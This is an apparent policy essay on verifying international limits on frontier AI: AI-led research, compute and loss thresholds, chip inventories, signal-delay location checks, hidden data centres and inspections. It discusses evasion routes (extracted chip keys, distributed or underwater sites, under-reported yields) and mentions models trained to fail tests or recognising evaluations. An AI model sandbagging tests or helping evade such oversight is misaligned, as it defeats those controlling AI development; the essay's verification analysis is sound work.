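Many people in the field worry most about AI systems that do the research that produces their successors, since progress could then outrun human oversight. A rule against this would address the danger more directly than any cap on compute. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Newsom, the state's outgoing governor, has recommended giving California authority to cap the compute a company devotes to AI doing AI research. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to build the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own.

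The cap would be measured in chip-hours, which the verifier would have to sort by purpose. The wait is measured in days, but someone still has to decide which work the rule covers. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company draws this line itself and that nobody outside can see whether it keeps to it. The problem would be worse between rival states, because research on how to make a model follow instructions reliably is safety work but also makes the model more useful to an army.

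A threshold could instead apply to the share of research done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. It put the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude at 26 percent in August 2026, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). But whether Claude "led" a piece of work is a matter of judgement, and a company near a legal limit would have an incentive to count less of its work as led by AI.

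The effect on the speed of progress is no easier to measure. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent months inside Anthropic with unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI-led research probably accounted for most of the increase. If a treaty forbade more than a doubling, that range would not settle whether Anthropic had complied. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests a different cause for the increase. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement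 learning arrived, and Anthropic may have had the same jump later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also suggests how intrusive such a rule would be. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, even though METR was an American evaluator that it had invited in. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic or an American inspector in Beijing would see less.

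### Triggers based on capability

Since compute is a poor measure of capability, several proposals call for measuring capability directly and basing duties on the results. Amodei's proposal would let authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities exceed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

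OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for a measure that developers can take before post-training begins. It is the pretraining loss, the average over a fixed set of text or code of

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A model that always gave the correct token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and an upgraded model with a loss of about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree not to go below a set loss until they had reached a stated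 milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

Such a limit would have to come quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model already had a loss of 0.732 in November. At that pace, the company would reach 0.70 two and a half months later, far sooner than governments could negotiate a treaty.

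Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists these models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
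| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, its smallest recent model scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and its largest scored 2.67. This is weak evidence that smaller models are less safe, because the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

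Another weakness is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how it runs the last part of pretraining. Kaplan argues that a combined score such as the Epoch index is harder to fake, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. That argument is reasonable for companies, but a government with a secret military model has no customers and could train the model to fail the tests.

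Other triggers concern one dangerous ability at a time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The test measures the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 20 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 out of 100 succeed without it, the difference is 10 percentage points. The standard error is 5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 20 points. Halving the error would take four times as many people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

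Timing also matters, because most testing rules apply before public release, but companies use their best models in-house first. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for its best released one, according to 机器之心. Holding a model back for tests also does not slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. Testing at the end of training would help, but by then the weights exist and someone could steal or hide them. A compute threshold is cruder, but a verifier can apply it before a training run starts.

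### Keeping the numbers current

The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, and that leading models use around 10²⁷. The worry about small developers is fair, but the 10²⁷ figure is much too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The bigger problem for an international verifier is that a 10²⁵ run needs only 1,000 chips for 290 days, so the verifier has to watch far more sites.

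A treaty could also lower its threshold automatically, dividing it by six each year. But six is only an estimate. If the correct figure were 3, the right threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10²⁴; if it were 10, the right threshold would be 10²³, 37 times lower. A threshold that falls too slowly would miss dangerous runs, while one that falls too fast would cover universities and hospitals.

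Regular technical review would correct such errors if the treaty lets experts change the number without a new round of ratification. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a threshold can become up to six times too high between annual reviews, but only about 1.6 times too high between quarterly ones. The reviewers would need recent efficiency figures from the leading companies, which guard them closely.

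### Compliance with the rule and safety

Even perfect verification of a technical rule can leave the danger in place. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, or that the model scored below a given level on a test, but someone would still have to show that the rule addresses the risk.

Suppose inspectors catch 90 percent of the runs that exceed a cap, but only 40 percent of dangerous models come from those runs. Inspectors would catch 36 percent of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.4), and perfect inspections would raise this only to 40 percent. Lowering the cap to cover 80 percent of dangerous models would raise it to 72 percent with the same inspections. After Kaplan's disclosure, negotiators have good reason to think that better thresholds would add more than better detection, at least for rules on single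 runs.

Scher and Thiergart would ideally allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. They used compute instead because AI safety researchers don't yet know enough to specify what such a case should contain. Until they do, compute may work better as a filter than as a limit. States could require training runs above a low compute threshold to be declared, and then require capability tests and agreed safeguards for the resulting models. A harmless project caught by the filter would face only some paperwork and a few tests, so negotiators could set the threshold well below the level they consider dangerous. States would still need to know where the chips are for the filter to work.

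## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

A verifier cannot judge what a country's AI chips have been doing all year without knowing how many the country has. Nobody has a complete list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were somewhere in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

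### Keeping the inventory

An inventory would begin with a baseline declaration, in which each party lists its AI chips by model, serial number and building. Inspectors would then check a random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing or fake, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling takes little effort, but it only tests the chips on the list, and a party that was cheating would leave its hidden chips off the list.

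To find chips that are missing from the list, the verifier has to compare it with what factories made and sold. This is possible for AI chips because their production is unusually concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Factory output is still somewhat uncertain because some chips on every silicon wafer don't work. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, it gets 300,000 working chips at a yield of 50 percent and 330,000 at 55 percent. Memory purchases would help the verifier choose between these figures, since each model of chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks.

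The verifier also has to trace each chip to its owner, and cannot rely on labels to do so. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over a scheme to send servers to China, alleging that they fooled auditors with substitute servers and transferred labels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. An identifier inside the chip is much harder to move. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* explains that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, puts a digital certificate into each of its data-centre chips at the factory. An inspector could send the chip a random number and have it return a signature that only that chip can produce.

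When a chip changes hands, both seller and buyer should report it, so that the verifier can compare the two reports. Trade statistics for 2024 and 2025 show this kind of mismatch. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with large-scale smuggling. An owner can also easily explain a missing chip by saying that it broke, so inspectors would want to watch scrapped chips being shredded or at least see the remains.

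Once a year, the verifier would draw up a balance like the IAEA's. The numbers here are invented.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 5,000,000 |
| New chips received | + 2,000,000 |
| Chips transferred abroad | − 300,000 |
| Chips scrapped | − 200,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 6,500,000 |
| Closing stock as counted | 6,435,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 65,000 (1 percent) |

The 65,000 missing chips provide 23.7 million chip-days a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so these chips could finish one in 45 days and eight in a year. To rule out a single such run within the year, the verifier would have to reduce the number of missing chips to below about 7,900, or 0.12 percent.

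That standard is demanding but may be achievable. Chips are countable items, like fuel assemblies, so the remainder should come from lost paperwork and shipments in transit, and inspectors can trace individual serial numbers, which they cannot do with grams of plutonium powder. But inspectors would have to keep improving their accounting. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If a country's stock grows at that rate and algorithms become six times more efficient within a year, a remainder of 1 percent will do in 3 days next year what takes 45 days now.

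### Locating chips by signal delay

Between counts, the verifier would like to check remotely that chips have stayed where their owners declared them. The most developed method uses the travel time of a signal. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose an owner has registered a chip at a data centre in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. If the signed answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so an answer from a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

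Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In practice, cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so the method gives only a rough location. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that Nvidia's software can indicate which country a chip is in, about as accurately as other internet location services. It would be less reliable near borders, such as the one between Shenzhen and Hong Kong, because each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km of uncertainty. It also cannot show whether a chip has moved to another building in the same city, which is acceptable for export controls but not for compute accounting.

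Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracts the key from a chip can put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which will answer the landmark server promptly and with a valid signature while the real chip trains a model in Shanghai. The delay measurement shows where the key is, which is also where the chip is only if the key cannot be extracted. Extraction would probably be too difficult for a smuggler with a few servers, but a state with its own chip laboratories might manage it, and one successful technique could work on every chip of the same design.

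Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could route location signals through proxies or switch them off. Proxies defeat systems that rely on internet addresses but not those that measure delay, because a proxy in Malaysia would still have to fetch the signature from Shanghai, which takes extra time. The objection about switching off is better, because a chip that stops responding may be broken, in storage or in another country. A treaty would have to count a chip as missing if it didn't respond for a long time, and require an inspection. Hoefer also points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A data centre in Malaysia can comply fully with the export rules "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

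Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, started in 2025 as data-centre management software that operators could decline to install (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). By early November 2026, Nvidia had made it compulsory for cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted to be official partners, although the software did not by default share locations with Nvidia or the US government (Infobae, *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and said the software would help US export officials with audits (Diario Libre, *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips*, 2026). The system then covered more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and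 Barten's count. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery but disclosed no penalties for failing them (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

American law was moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law (TechRadar, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). A House committee passed it in March 2026, and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to vote, but it has passed a defence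 bill every year for half a century. Under the latest text, either location tracking or inventory monitoring would be acceptable.

An export law covers only the chips that America sends abroad. A treaty would also have to cover chips that Huawei makes in China and chips in Virginia, where Chinese officials would want their own landmark servers. Trust is already low. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and the company denies there are any.

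### What smuggling shows about tracking

US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether anyone can track AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100, which does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's.

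Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the volume each one handled, which gave 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a range of 10 to 80 percent for that share, with a median of 25 percent based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

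Other estimates are both higher and lower. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, which could mean up to 1.5 million chips of a recent type. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*) that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent. Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors know about, so Nvidia's number is better read as a minimum. Even half of one percent would be too large a remainder for the invented country above.

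One company's records come close to a real material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia inspected its sites, it catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, which Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 26 days. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and there may be an innocent explanation, but nobody has published one.

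These figures probably understate how well chip tracking would work under a treaty. There was no baseline declaration, few officials were checking, and buying the chips broke no Chinese law. If China joined a treaty, it would have to declare its chips, including smuggled ones. But smuggled chips would also be the easiest to leave out, because no seller has an honest record of where they went. All 660,000 together could do 10²⁶ operations in less than five days. An American analyst would struggle to tell whether a Chinese declaration was incomplete, since Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide.

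### Looking for hidden sites

Chips outside the inventory still need space, power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the outward signs of a data centre diminish as it gets smaller. The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier chip-day calculation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Data centres of at least this size | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
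|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on a hospital or supermarket | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 7.9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 79 years |

A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

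The classifier had images of known data centres, and finding unknown ones is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's mapping project, which uses satellite images, building permits and company documents, had identified sites housing 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. The project concentrated on the largest sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. Once analysts find a site, they can estimate its capacity from its cooling fans, but TechSpot reports that the estimate may be off by a factor of two.

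Infrared images can show heat from a building whose purpose is not obvious. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers this promising, but lists two countermeasures, building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that thermal images would probably miss a running underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water.

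Electricity records can reveal a large load that stays the same day and night, a possible sign of a data centre. Grid operators could provide the records under a treaty, and spies might get them without one. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. If the rate were 2 percent, screening 30,000 sites that do no AI training would flag 600. A state could avoid the grid by putting the chips inside a power station or, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, running them from naval reactors.

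Loan, procurement and trade records have been surprisingly useful for tracing chips. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США* describes how Bloomberg found a banned 72-chip Nvidia system in Shanghai because a company had offered it as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. Analysts found that military units had sought Nvidia hardware in about 500 of 3,800 Chinese procurement records (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*). C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, traced diverted chips through trade data and says that its findings almost certainly understate the total. Baker and colleagues suggest also using the records of firms that supply other specialised data-centre equipment. But the Chinese buyers had little reason to hide their purchases from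 their own government, and a secret state project would keep its tenders and loans out of public records.

Signals intelligence can produce similarly lucky finds. Lava, an Israeli security firm, spotted 32 banned chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom through a monitoring tool that operators often leave reachable from outside, but could not tell which building the chips were in. Intelligence agencies can presumably do far more by intercepting communications, recruiting sources and noticing when well-known AI researchers stop publishing or change jobs. Insiders may be the best source on a site that looks like a warehouse. The success rates of these methods are not public, so outside estimates of what a state could hide can only be rough.

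### How much a state could hide, and for how long

Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out that a state could actively hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. Their rough upper bound is the million or so chips that nobody can trace. They stress that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that the effects of active concealment are very uncertain. They also leave out gaming chips and ordinary processors.

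Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would need 150 to 200 MW, which an undersea cable can easily supply. The main obstacle is maintenance. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours, and technicians could not enter a sealed steel capsule to make even simple repairs. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but at great cost and with long delays. It would also need shipyards that can build pressure hulls and some of the 20 to 30 ships that can lay power cables, all of which can be monitored by satellite or ship-tracking. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites or disguised factories more likely.

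Neither paper estimates how long a site would stay hidden. Smuggling cases offer some indirect evidence. On 1 October 2026, US authorities announced the arrest of Earthmade Computer's owner for allegedly sending servers to China in 2023 and 2024, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over purchases in 2024 and 2025. Investigators may have known earlier, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Still, delays of many months are too long when 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

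The chance of detecting a secret project depends heavily on whether the state has to build a site for it. Suppose the verifier has a 5 percent chance of discovering the project in any month. A state that spends two years building a site and one month training has a 28 percent chance of staying hidden (0.95²⁵). If it moves chips into an existing building and finishes within three months, its chance is 86 percent. The 5 percent is a guess, and the real figure would probably be higher during construction, which would widen the gap between the two cases.

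### Training spread over many sites

A state could also split a training run across several smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider a run that uses 100,000 H100s in 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes and less than the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre.

Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because the sites must exchange so much data. For a model with a trillion weights and a step every 10 seconds, each site would have to send about 2 terabytes per step, or about 1,600 gigabits a second. In distributed training, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. If they combine them every 500 steps, the average falls to about 3 gigabits a second, which an ordinary fibre connection can carry. Google has already trained Gemini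 models across several data centres, though over its own very fast network.

Less frequent sharing makes training less efficient, and researchers have demonstrated the methods that share least often mainly at small scale. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state breaking a treaty would accept this loss of efficiency. If splitting the run took 30 percent more computing, the 29-day run would take 38 days. Splitting the work protects a state much better from satellites than from spies, because 20 sites need 20 sets of staff, suppliers and power connections, and an informant at any one of them could expose the project.

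### Why chips are easier to follow than buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should mainly track chips from the factory onwards and treat the search for buildings as a supplement. Their main reason is that training can be distributed across sites, and a state that had the chips could probably hide each 5,000-chip cluster. They also argue that counting data centres is poorly targeted. In 2024, when they wrote, more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings run classified government networks, so inspectors would spend much of their time in sensitive places that contain no AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors, so they would be far easier to monitor than the thousands of buildings that could hold the chips.

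Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by asking which part of a verification system fails first as dangerous training runs get smaller. A chip given an identifier at a monitored factory can stay in the inventory whether a violation needs 100,000 chips or 1,000, but searching for buildings works much less well at the smaller size. If a treaty controlled all new production, verifiers would need to search only for chips made before it began, which would slowly wear out and fall behind newer ones. But better algorithms may keep an old hidden cluster dangerous for years.

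Smuggling is the obvious objection to this strategy, but domestic Chinese production is a more lasting one. Much of what outsiders know about chips in China comes from American sales records, customs data and court cases, which would not show how many processors Huawei makes for Chinese customers. Huawei has said that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to The Korea Times. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. A state could more easily under-report a known factory's output. In the earlier example, reporting a yield of 50 percent when the true figure was 55 would hide 30,000 chips. To catch that, the verifier would need people or instruments inside Chinese factories, with access to production records that manufacturers treat as some of their most valuable secrets.

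## Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Physical inspection of data centres requires no new technology, and Ansari classes it as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Ansari cites an assessment that nobody can yet carry out the most demanding version, which adds destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. No treaty has sent inspectors into a rival's AI data centres, so plans for such visits have to borrow from export controls, nuclear safeguards and draft treaties.

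### A visit to a declared data centre

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that the company send a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of its escorts before inspectors arrive. A treaty body would already hold much of this information. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a draft treaty that would require states to update a register of their chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. With those records, inspectors could name a site at short notice and choose which racks to open once inside.

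At the door, the inspectors would check the escorts' identities against the list. This matters because in the Supermicro smuggling case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the defendants had thousands of non-working replica servers and set some of them out for both a company audit and a government inspection.

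Inspectors could expose a replica by switching it on. They would count the chips in each chosen rack, check their serial numbers and signatures, and time them on a standard calculation. A cheap computer using a stolen key to forge signatures would be too slow to pass the timing test.

Baker and colleagues warn about hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the measured power with the cooling and electrical equipment on site. They also suggest visits during construction, as the IAEA does to check that a nuclear plant has no hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors should also trace the network cables, since a fast link to an undeclared building could join two clusters into one.

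Before leaving, the team would seal storerooms and unused racks and check the cameras at the exits. Sealing working racks would be a nuisance because technicians need to open them to replace chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace more than one a day. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so the site would have to log each replacement and keep the old chip.

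The team would also pick random hours from the past few months and ask which jobs ran on which racks. It could check the answers against electricity bills, customer invoices and staff rotas. A company would find it tedious to forge all of these consistently, but a government that controlled the company could probably do so.

The exit report would list the chips checked, any discrepancies and the site's explanations. The host should be able to add objections, refuse a request that seems unrelated to compliance and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. The report would record the refusal, and the parties would decide how to interpret it. Baker and colleagues would also let the host take apart a random sample of the verifier's measuring devices to look for unauthorised functions.

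Avellar and Grunewald describe two cheaper substitutes for a visit. In a video inspection, staff carry a camera around the building while a remote auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. This makes it harder, but not impossible, to use AI-generated footage. Alternatively, the verifier could name a chip by serial number and require the owner to deliver it to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

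### How many racks to open

Take a data centre with 1,400 racks of 72 chips each, about 100,000 chips in all. If *D* of its *N* racks are misdeclared (empty, say, or full of replicas) and inspectors open *n* at random, the chance that they find none of the bad ones is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with *n* factors

The table shows how many racks they must open for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

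| Misdeclared racks | Share of the site | Racks to open |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 10 percent | 29 |
| 70 | 5 percent | 58 |
| 14 | 1 percent | 269 |
| 1 | 0.07 percent | 1,330 |

About 110 racks hold enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. If all 110 were missing from this one site, inspectors would need to open only 37 racks. But a careful cheat would take a few racks from each of many sites. In the invented country with 6.5 million chips, inspectors would then have to open about 2,400 racks nationwide for the same 95 percent chance of detection. A few dozen teams could do that in a week or two.

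Inspectors should pick some racks from the declaration, to check for declared machines that are missing, and others by walking the floor, to look for machines that the owner never declared.

### Resident inspectors, routine visits and challenge inspections

Routine visits work well for counting chips, because a chip missing in March will probably still be missing in June. They are much worse at catching a training run. One random visit a year has an 8 percent chance of falling within a 29-day run. Monthly random visits would raise the chance to 63 percent and weekly ones to 99 percent, though inspectors would still have to recognise the run when they saw it.

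Inspectors who visit that often could instead be stationed on site. Scher and colleagues want continuous verification at every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. They would start with on-site inspectors because they don't trust the security of today's chips enough to rely on remote checks. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present.

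Challenge inspections are for undeclared sites. Under the draft treaty, the host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch it and search people and vehicles leaving. This would work well against hidden hardware, since a rack of 72 chips weighs more than a tonne, but badly against hidden software. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

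A serious flaw in the draft, though, is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better because its council can stop an inspection only with a three-quarters majority. The draft also lets the inspected party approve the inspectors, which is reasonable if it approves a standing list in advance but lets it delay inspections if it can object each time.

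### Switching a site off

Inspectors can check whether chips are running even when they cannot tell what the chips are doing. To shut down a data centre, the operator stops the jobs and opens the main breakers, and the inspectors lock and seal the breakers. The inspectors also have to disable the backup generators, which can often carry the whole load. Sealing the cooling plant also helps, because densely packed racks overheat within minutes without cooling. Cameras or regular visits can then confirm that the seals are intact and the chips are still there.

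Checking that a site is shut down requires very little precision. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 MW in operation, so a 1 percent error in the power meter could hide 1,000 working chips. When the site is shut down, lights, alarms and offices might draw 0.5 MW. Even if all of that secretly went to chips, it would run about 500, which would need 16 years to do 10²⁶ operations.

Leaving 100,000 H100 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day in lost use, or about $1.75 billion a year, at a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, which Baker and colleagues use in a calculation. Hospitals, banks and everyone else who relied on the site would also lose their services.

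Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a last resort, but one that stays reliable when other checks leave doubts. Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. This rule would give companies a strong reason to help develop better checks, since each improvement would let them turn more chips back on. The main weakness of shutdown is that the chips survive, so a state that left the treaty could break the seals and resume training within days.

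### Opening AI companies to foreign auditors

Choussat and Khoja think governments could verify much subtler limits now. Their 2026 AI Frontiers essay, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. Companies already keep most of this material, and according to Choussat and Khoja, most of them also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for possible violations.

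The main advantage of inspectors over power meters is that they could see what work was for. To enforce a limit on automated AI research, they could start with the jobs that used the most compute, read the discussions behind them and question the people responsible. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised. For post-training, they could test a model before and after, and check which skills the training tasks were meant to improve.

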